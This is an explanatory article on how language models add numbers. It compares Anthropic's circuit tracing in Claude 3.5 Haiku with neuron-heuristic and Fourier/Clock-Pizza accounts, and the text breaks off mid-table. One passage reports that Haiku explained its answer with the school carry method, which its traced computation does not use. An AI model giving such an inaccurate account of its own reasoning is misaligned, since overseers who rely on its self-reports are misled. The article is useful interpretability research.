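# How language models add numbers: Anthropic's addition circuit compared with other interpretability findings

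## Anthropic's account: separate paths for rough size and last digit

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can add two-digit numbers in a single pass, without writing out steps. They learn to do this during training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. The finished weights come with no explanation of how they perform addition. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out a model's computation from its weights and the activity they produce. Addition is a convenient test case because researchers can list every input and check every answer.

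Research groups have given different answers to how a language model gets from "36+59=" to 95. These include a large collection of simple rules in single neurons and a scheme that adds numbers as angles on circles. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published its own answer in March 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes one set of paths that estimates roughly how large the sum is and another that works out its last digit exactly. The researchers found this instead of two mechanisms one might naturally expect, a huge memorised table of sums or the column method taught in school.

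### Tokens, layers and transcoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, word fragments, numbers or symbols. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model Anthropic studied, numbers such as 36, 59 and 95 are single tokens, so the model must choose both digits of the answer at once. It cannot write the ones digit first, as a pupil adding by hand would.

At each token position, the model maintains a long vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a position. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and multiplies a fixed output vector by the result. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for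 each possible next token. The token with the highest score is the most likely output. For a sum, most of the computation happens at the equals sign, after attention has brought in information about the two numbers.

The last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10, or its value "modulo 10", so 95 is 5 modulo 10. Much of the literature on addition in neural networks uses this notation and two kinds of experiment. In activation patching, researchers copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another and watch how the output changes. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero, or to its average value, to see what the model can no longer do.

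Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) works around this with a transcoder, a more readable substitute for the MLP layers. Each unit, called a feature, takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and stays at zero unless that sum passes a threshold. Training pushes the transcoder to match the output of the real MLP layers while keeping few features active at a time. The study uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can write to all later MLP outputs.

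The researchers use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the candidate outputs, plus "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between the two. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold, so the graph breaks that input into separate contributions. This works because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed at the values they took on that prompt. The raw graphs are enormous, so the researchers prune them and then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

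### From 36+59 to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Haiku does not need the "calc:" prefix, but the team also studied a small 18-layer research model, which does much better with the prefix. On sums of this form with numbers from 0 to 99, Haiku was right every time and the small model was right 98.6% of the time.

In the labels below, "~" means "approximately" and "_" stands for any digit, so "_6" is a number ending in 6. The graph runs through these stages:

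| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | ~30, ~59 | _6, _9 |
| "Add" features, which register one number to be added | add ~57 | add _9 |
| Lookup-table features, which register a pair | ~40 + ~50, ~36 + ~60 | _6 + _9 |
| Sum features | sum ~92 | sum ends in 5 |
| Combination | sum ends in 95 | sum ends in 95 |

Ameisen and colleagues divide the left-hand side into a low-precision and a moderate-precision path, which together produce the estimate near 92. Each number in the labels is the middle of a range, so ~36 and ~60 can lead to ~92. Some ranges are a couple of units wide, and others are as wide as 50.

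No step in the graph carries a one. The school method adds each column separately, so when 6+9 makes 15, it has to carry the extra ten to the tens column. Haiku's size paths use the approximate value of each full number, so their estimate already includes most of what the ones digits contribute. For an estimate of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so picking the nearest one gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 is off by 6 and would lead to 85 instead.

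The size paths therefore need more than the tens digits, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can come to anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. "Nearest" describes the outcome rather than a separate operation. The size features raise the logits of numbers around 92, the last-digit features raise the logits of numbers ending in 5, and both raise the logit of 95. Features for "sum ends in 95" then reinforce the result. Ameisen and colleagues report that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

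### Operand plots and the parallelogram constraint

The labels are better supported here than in most work of this kind. For each feature, the researchers recorded its activity at the equals sign on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a 100 × 100 grid, an "operand plot". Nikankin and colleagues had earlier drawn such plots for neurons. Features that depend on only one of the numbers produce horizontal or vertical stripes, and features that depend on the sum produce diagonals, because pairs with the same total, such as 36+59 and 40+55, lie on the same diagonal. The _6 + _9 feature produces a regular lattice of points, one wherever the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and a low-precision lookup feature produces a smudge.

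Within this range of sums, the plot describes the feature's behaviour completely. The usual method, reading samples of text on which a feature is active, misled the team even on arithmetic. Using it alone, they at first mistook a _6 + _9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow where it was active.

Why should there be a lookup stage at all? Ameisen and colleagues trace it to a limit on what one unit can compute, which they call the parallelogram constraint. Suppose a unit receives a contribution u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, plus a constant c, and fires when the total p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c exceeds a threshold. Then

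p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions and the constant twice. If the unit fires for 1+4 and for 2+3, the left side is more than twice the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. A unit meant to detect "the sum is 5" would therefore also fire for 1+3, which is 4, or for 2+4, which is 6. No choice of weights avoids this.

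A lookup-table feature avoids this problem because it detects only one pair of last digits. If "first number ends in 6" and "second number ends in 9" each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit fires only when both conditions hold. A later unit can then combine the lookup features whose sums end in the same digit. Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, from 0+5 to 9+6, so a unit that fires when any of them is present correctly detects "sum ends in 5".

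The connections in the transcoder fit this arrangement. Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features independently of any particular prompt, keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Features for 6+9 and for 7+8 both feed "sum ends in 5". The _6 + _9 features also feed features for sums such as 15, 25 and 35, and "add _9" feeds other entries of the digit table, including _9 + _9 and _0 + _9. So the pathway for 36+59 is one instance of a wider pattern. The constraint proves only that some intermediate step has to come between the two numbers and a feature of their sum. A model could in principle use an intermediate step other than a table of digit pairs.

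### What happens when researchers suppress a feature

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, and Haiku might work differently. To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. They set the features in a group to a negative multiple of their normal activations, kept the attention patterns fixed, and measured the effect on later features and on the output.

Suppressing the last-digit feature of either number shut down the whole last-digit path (the _6 + _9 features, "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 95") but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features ~30 and ~59 weakened the low-precision lookup features and the size estimate, while the last-digit path stayed active. This is good evidence for two separable computations, because in the school method the tens digit depends on the carry, so damage to the ones column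 should spread.

Haiku confidently answered 98 when _6 was suppressed, and it answered 91 when _9 was suppressed. Both answers are in the nineties but have the wrong last digit, which is what damage to the last-digit path should produce. Replacing the suppressed digit with the other one would explain 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would give 92 rather than 91 in the second case, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such number patterns.

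When the researchers instead suppressed the _6 + _9 lookup features, the output spread over about 5 neighbouring numbers. This spread indicates how precise the remaining size information is, and a range of 5 consecutive numbers contains at most one with a given last digit. Suppressing "sum ends in 95" spread the output more widely.

These interventions are stronger than ablation, which sets features to zero and often fails to change the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so that the rest keeps working unless the intervention overcompensates. They also searched over layers for the place where each intervention had the largest effect. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to match the graph, so the informative results are those further downstream, especially the changed answers.

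### The same features in other settings

The lookup features also activate for sums that are not written with a plus sign. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) searched ordinary text for places where the _6 + _9 feature was active. One was a table of astronomical observations in which a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45. Another was a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount with each row.

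The most telling case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which the model has to supply the year, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the last digits being added are again 9 and 6. The attribution graph for this prompt contains five features that also appear in plain sums, together with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the _6 + _9 features with _9 + _9 features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is the change expected from the features' labels, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, and it occurred in a text that contains no sum. It is better evidence than the suppression of _6 in the original prompt, because the researchers inserted a specific alternative and got the digit it should give. How the model recognises that a citation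 calls for addition remains unexplained.

Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given the code fragment "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the output 9 by default, but other features detect that the expression continues with a multiplication and activate another path that uses the 9 to reach 27.

Haiku describes its method quite differently. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36+59 in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same input, add, lookup and sum features as before. They think the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations of the school method in its training text, but learned to add without any such guide. A model's explanation of how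 it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence of how it computed it, even when the answer is correct and the explanation is mathematically sound.

### Limits of the method

The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Each graph represents this error with error nodes, which influence other nodes but whose causes can't be traced. The absence of a component from a graph, such as a carry, is therefore weaker evidence than the presence of a component that passes an intervention test.

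Two systems can give the same outputs by different means, so even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the substitute works the way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues checked this on the 18-layer model by disturbing both in the same way. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also traces information from the two numbers to the equals sign without explaining why the model moves it there.

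The three-path diagram also looks clean partly because researchers chose the groups and wrote the labels. No automatic procedure they tried could replace this work, which Anthropic estimates takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Addition is probably among the most favourable of these cases, because researchers can check the labels against operand plots, a check that isn't possible for a feature about, say, harmful requests.

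Groups outside Anthropic have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma 2 and Llama. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed the results on Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability work. In the review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model computes 57+39 but does not directly show how it computes x+y in general. They add that transcoders may break up geometric patterns in how a model represents numbers. The operand plots and the prompt-independent weights are somewhat more general than a single trace, but both still describe addition in terms of the features the transcoder happened to learn.

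## The view that models add with many simple rules

A transcoder's features belong to a substitute model, but researchers can also study the language model's own neurons. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, five months before Anthropic published its account. They asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure, such as column addition, or by recalling answers from training data. They concluded that models do something in between, using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple memorised rules that each raise the score of the right answer a little. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already found that attention carries information about the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers turn it into the result, but they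 had not explained how the MLP layers do this.

### Locating the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A typical prompt was "226-68=". As with Haiku, each number in the prompt was a single token, and so was the answer. The figures below are for Llama3-8B unless another model is named.

The first step was activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with answer r, such as 226-68, and on another with answer r′, such as 21+17. They then copied the activation of one attention head or MLP layer from the second run into the first and measured

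E = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)],

where P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the copy. E is large when the copied activation pushes the model away from r and towards r′.

Only a few attention heads mattered, six for addition and 20 for multiplication. Each of the most general heads copies information from one token to the last position. The first MLP layer adds properties such as "greater than 100" or "ends in 8" to each number's representation. MLP layers in the second half of the model act at the equals sign.

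These components form the "circuit". To test whether it is sufficient, the researchers replaced the activation of everything outside it with an average over all arithmetic prompts. They then computed NL, the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, and from it the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)).

"Nothing" is a model in which every component has its average activation. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than "nothing". The average F over the four operations was 0.96. F compares logits, so this doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of problems right. A wrong number can still have a slightly higher logit than the right one.

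Nikankin and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the model's activations. Each layer and token position had its own probe, which chose among 1,000 candidate answers. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 of the model's 32 layers. From that layer on, the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs, so these MLPs probably produce the answer.

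Patching single neurons in these layers showed that few have much effect. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their average activations. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for an operation are specific to it, so the researchers treated addition as a separate circuit.

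### The rules

The researchers drew an operand plot for each of these neurons. They also worked out which answers the neuron's fixed output vector favours. Most neurons fitted one or more of these types:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | sums from 240 to 270 |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a given remainder | a number that leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
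| Digit pattern | a number or the result has given digits in given places | sums ending in 64 |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | subtractions whose answer is 0 |

A fifth type, for division only, favours a handful of unrelated results.

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to a combination of the two numbers being added and raises the logits of answers that fit. For example, the neuron for sums from 240 to 270 raises the logits of 250 to 259 the most. An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the numbers being added, and often supplies information to later layers instead of raising the logits of sensible answers. One such neuron, in layer 16, fires when that number is small, but the answers whose logits it raises most include 922, 169 and 322.

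For 226-68, a neuron in layer 24 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180. It slightly raises the logits of 158 and the 30 other numbers in that interval. Suppose a second neuron fires for results from 130 to 160, and a third for results ending in 8. Then 158 is the only number whose logit all three raise. No single neuron has to compute 158, because the model outputs the number with the highest total logit. Anthropic's account combines a size estimate with a last digit in much the same way, but the bag of heuristics has many more overlapping contributions.

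The researchers used a program to match neurons to rules. If k prompts fit a rule, the program finds the k prompts on which a neuron is most active and counts a match if at least 60% of them fit the rule. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit that its output vector gives to the correct answer. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons implement at least one rule.

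That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50%. For "the first number ends in 8", the chance overlap is only about 10%. The program can also try many rules, because the divisors it uses (2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15) give 83 possible remainder rules for the result alone. The researchers had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating false matches and misses by hand.

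### Removing the neurons behind a rule

Knockout experiments provide better evidence that the labels mean something. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues took one rule at a time, set all its neurons to zero, and tested 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on the others. The researchers say the model still got most of the fitting prompts right because some neurons fail to fire on prompts that fit their rule and because several rules support each answer.

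In the second experiment, the researchers listed the rules that a prompt's numbers and correct answer satisfied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, this reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. The labels therefore predict which neurons a particular problem needs, which is a harder test than explaining an activation plot after the fact.

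To find out why the model gets some problems wrong, the researchers compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more fitting neurons on average, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. The fitting neurons on those prompts gave the right answer slightly less total support, but the difference is small, so weak support is at best a partial explanation.

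### How the rules develop in training

A model might learn a systematic method early in training and replace it with rules later. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by comparing the final Pythia-6.9B model, at 143,000 training steps, with released copies from every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance. The final set of rule neurons built up gradually. At each earlier stage, neurons that kept their rule until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of all rule neurons' contribution. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On their project page, they conclude that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is "unlikely".

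However, the final Pythia model gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right with numbers up to 300, while Llama3-8B gets 97% and 96%. Stronger models may acquire their rules differently. The knockouts also cannot distinguish independent rules from an algorithm that runs through the same neurons, because removing those neurons would disable either.

### Independent rules or parts of a procedure

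Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a single, cohesive procedure that works for any numbers, and they take the model's mistakes as a sign that it lacks one. But a model could also make mistakes because it carries out a general procedure imprecisely.

Another difficulty is that people defined the rule types. The researchers looked at activation plots, wrote down the patterns they recognised and searched for more neurons with those patterns. They would count a neuron for results divisible by 5 as a separate rule, even if it works as part of a system. The remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine a number's last digit, so an odd result divisible by 5 must end in 5. A full set of neurons for these remainders, combined with a close enough estimate of the sum's size, would give the right answer for any two numbers in its range. Classifying the neurons one at a time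 would produce the same labels whether or not they formed such a set.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of this kind. It describes groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B, with each group mainly controlling one digit of a three-digit answer, and suggests that many heuristic neurons are parts of these groups. For example, a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 fires for results ending in 4 or 9, so it could belong to the ones group. A neuron for results from 200 to 290 could belong to the hundreds group. Among the 20 most digit-sensitive neurons per group in each of layers 15 to 24, the team found a neuron for even results in the ones group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group.

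Baeumel and colleagues call this result preliminary. It also follows partly from their method, because they selected neurons for the ones group by their response to the ones digits. Other researchers have proposed different kinds of organisation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons grouped by the period with which they fire. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a definite algorithm based on Fourier features, which encode a number's position within a repeating period.

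Some work on multiplication supports the conclusion that models lack an algorithm. According to *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, models that learn to multiply long numbers soon get the first and last digits of the answer right but struggle with the middle ones. The simplest shortcuts, which depend on the fewest input tokens, also work better for the first and last digits than for the middle ones. This suggests that models learn easy shortcuts first and add more complex ones later. These results don't establish whether models do short additions the same way.

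Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule types reflect patterns that people recognise, and they would prefer a method that finds the model's own abstractions without this bias. The neurons that matched no type may follow rules that nobody has thought of. The researchers also warn that models which read one digit at a time might work differently, since the procedures people use depend on splitting numbers into digits.

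Gemma 2 9B, one of the models Baeumel and colleagues studied, outputs numbers one digit at a time. For 347+231, it first has to output only the 5 of 578. At that step, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller, short-lived group for the tens, which may help detect a carry, and none for the ones. A neuron that favours complete answers such as 158 would not help at that step.

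### The same sum in symbols, words and code

All of Nikankin and colleagues' prompts used bare symbols. If the neurons encode rules about numbers, the model should also use them when the same sum appears in a sentence or a line of code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in July 2026 on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They wrote the same kinds of problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and the answer was always a single token at the end.

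For each format and operation, they ranked neurons on 100 correctly solved prompts and kept another 100 for evaluation. They used a fast approximation of activation patching to select 2,000 candidates per layer, then exact patching to pick the best 200. The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and declined further down the ranking.

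Naganna and colleagues then tested the shared neurons, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. When they kept about 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer and replaced the activations of all other late-layer neurons with their averages, faithfulness for addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model. When they replaced only the shared neurons' activations, faithfulness fell quickly, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

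Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one, using up to 600 problems for each pair of formats. With about 50 neurons per layer, copying from code or word problems into symbolic prompts corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most such failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest, because the successful run has already computed the answer and the copied neurons help to write it, so they could correct the output whatever had gone wrong in the failed run.

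Naganna and colleagues also classified each shared neuron separately in each format, using the same 60% threshold. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the labelled neurons received exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, compared with about 5% by chance. The average over the four operations was 30.6%. Many of the remaining neurons kept some of their rule types and changed others, so a neuron can matter in every format without fitting the same rule in each. The most common rule types for addition concerned the result's digits, followed by its remainder and its range.

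## The view that models add by combining angles

Last digits repeat every ten numbers, so one can place them at ten points on a circle. According to a third account of addition, a model represents a number as angles on several such circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The idea comes from research on tiny networks trained only on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a+b is divided by a fixed number p. On a clock, for example, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

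### Modular addition in small networks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind language models, to add modulo 113. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

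The trained network represents each number a by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113 is the angle between one number and the next, and the network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so each number has a place on five circles. The network then combines two numbers in the way these identities describe:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

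sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point at the summed angle. Each candidate answer c scores cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. On a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. Adding the scores from five circles widens the gap, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

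A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. This is strong evidence for the final scoring formula. Nanda and colleagues also found the products of sines and cosines in the MLP layer's output, but they did not explain how the layer's neurons compute them.

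Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm and described a rival. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention is constant, using p = 59. Variable attention gives a network a way to multiply its two inputs, and the constant version lacks it. That version averages the two points instead, which gives a midpoint inside the circle at

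cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)].

The part in square brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "Pizza". Finding the right slice requires absolute values rather than products, and MLP neurons can compute absolute values easily. The score for a candidate c becomes

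|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers. The factor is zero when they lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles that place different pairs of numbers opposite each other. In one of the Pizza networks, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

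When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They then varied the strength of attention between the two designs. As attention got stronger, networks tended to switch from the Pizza to the Clock, and the switch was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed stronger attention to use the Clock. Only 34% of their one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular number representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

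The Pizza's midpoint carries only half the summed angle, so the MLP layer has to double it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how. Each neuron responds to the half-angle shifted by its own offset φ, and its effect on the output is shifted by 2φ. The neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With enough neurons at evenly spread offsets, their total approximates an integral:

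∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, as in the numerical integration taught in calculus courses. In the main network they studied, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5%.

Yet the Clock formula fitted this Pizza network's complete logits better, explaining 98% of their variance compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced the better fit to a weaker second wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency. This second wave strengthens the correct answer for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method is weak. A network that uses the Pizza method can therefore produce outputs that resemble the Clock's.

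### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two methods are closely related, treating both as versions of an "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". The exact theorem states that remainders after division by numbers with no common factor can identify a number uniquely. For instance, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

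A prime p, such as 59, has no smaller factors to use in this way. Instead, each neuron is active for a set of evenly spaced answers that includes the right one, and neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets. Only the right answer gets strong support from all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that, if neurons follow simple waves, the number of frequencies needed to make the right answer stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of p. The networks they trained, with one to four layers, followed this pattern. The researchers still allow that Clock and Pizza circuits might compute the waves differently.

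In a follow-up, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject even that difference. If a network used the Clock as described, its MLP neurons would receive a point on the rim of the circle, at the summed angle. In networks with either kind of attention, the researchers found that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

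When the two offsets are equal, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency form a filled disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, even in a "Clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The two designs gave nearly identical results in comparisons across hundreds of trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their evidence concerns the step before the MLP neurons and does not contradict the cosine scoring of answers. They studied only modular addition.

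Papers from 2026 describe the algorithm differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to modular multiplication, presents the Clock and the Pizza as alternative algorithms, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the Clock. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares it to a majority vote, in which each neuron's contribution is biased by its frequency and offset but the total favours the right answer. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail the definition of an algorithm should include. The networks share an algorithm if the definition covers only waves of several frequencies that together pick out one answer, but if it also covers how the networks combine the two numbers, the 2025 measurements favour something like the Pizza.

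### Fourier features in a language model

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found periodic patterns in GPT-2-XL, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around and a language model therefore has no obvious need for circles. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

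The researchers converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520. They then used a Fourier transform to split these logits into waves. A wave with period 2 favours either even or odd numbers, one with period 10 favours numbers with a particular last digit, and one with a very long period favours numbers within a broad range. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

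Zhou and colleagues filtered these waves out of the layers' outputs to test whether the model depends on them. A "short" period here means roughly 10 or less.

| Waves removed | Accuracy, attention filtered | Accuracy, MLPs filtered | Accuracy, both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. This matches the division between rough size and last digit that Anthropic later found in Haiku, although the earlier model partly splits the two tasks between MLP and attention layers.

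The periodic patterns come from the model's original training on general text. When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL only on the sums, starting from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy and showed no such patterns. GPT-2-small, trained the same way, reached only 53.95%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when they gave it fixed number embeddings (the vectors that represent number tokens at the input) from a model already trained on text.

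*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of network and simple word embeddings, but only some of these systems cleanly encode remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. A periodic pattern therefore does not prove that a model can use it for arithmetic, and the filter experiments are more informative than the patterns themselves.

### Numbers on a helix

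Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without fine-tuning. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively. They propose that the residual stream at a number's token has the form

h(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

- a itself, the linear term
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

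The researchers fit a matrix C to the model's activations, and this matrix determines the direction and strength of each value in the residual stream. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, because the point moves around a circle while the linear term moves it steadily along an axis. With four periods, four circles share that axis, forming what they call a generalised helix.

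"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" uses periods 2, 5 and 10 because a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations has peaks there. It includes period 100 partly for the same reason and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appears when the analysis covers 360 numbers but not when it covers 361, though later tests suggest that the model does use this period. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so the formula applies most directly to numbers below 100.

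On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. Their sum is 342 degrees, the position of 95.

A simple scoring rule shows how the periods work together. Give each candidate c the score

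S(c) = the sum over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of cos(2π(36+59−c)/T).

This is an illustration with equal weights, not a measurement from any model.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
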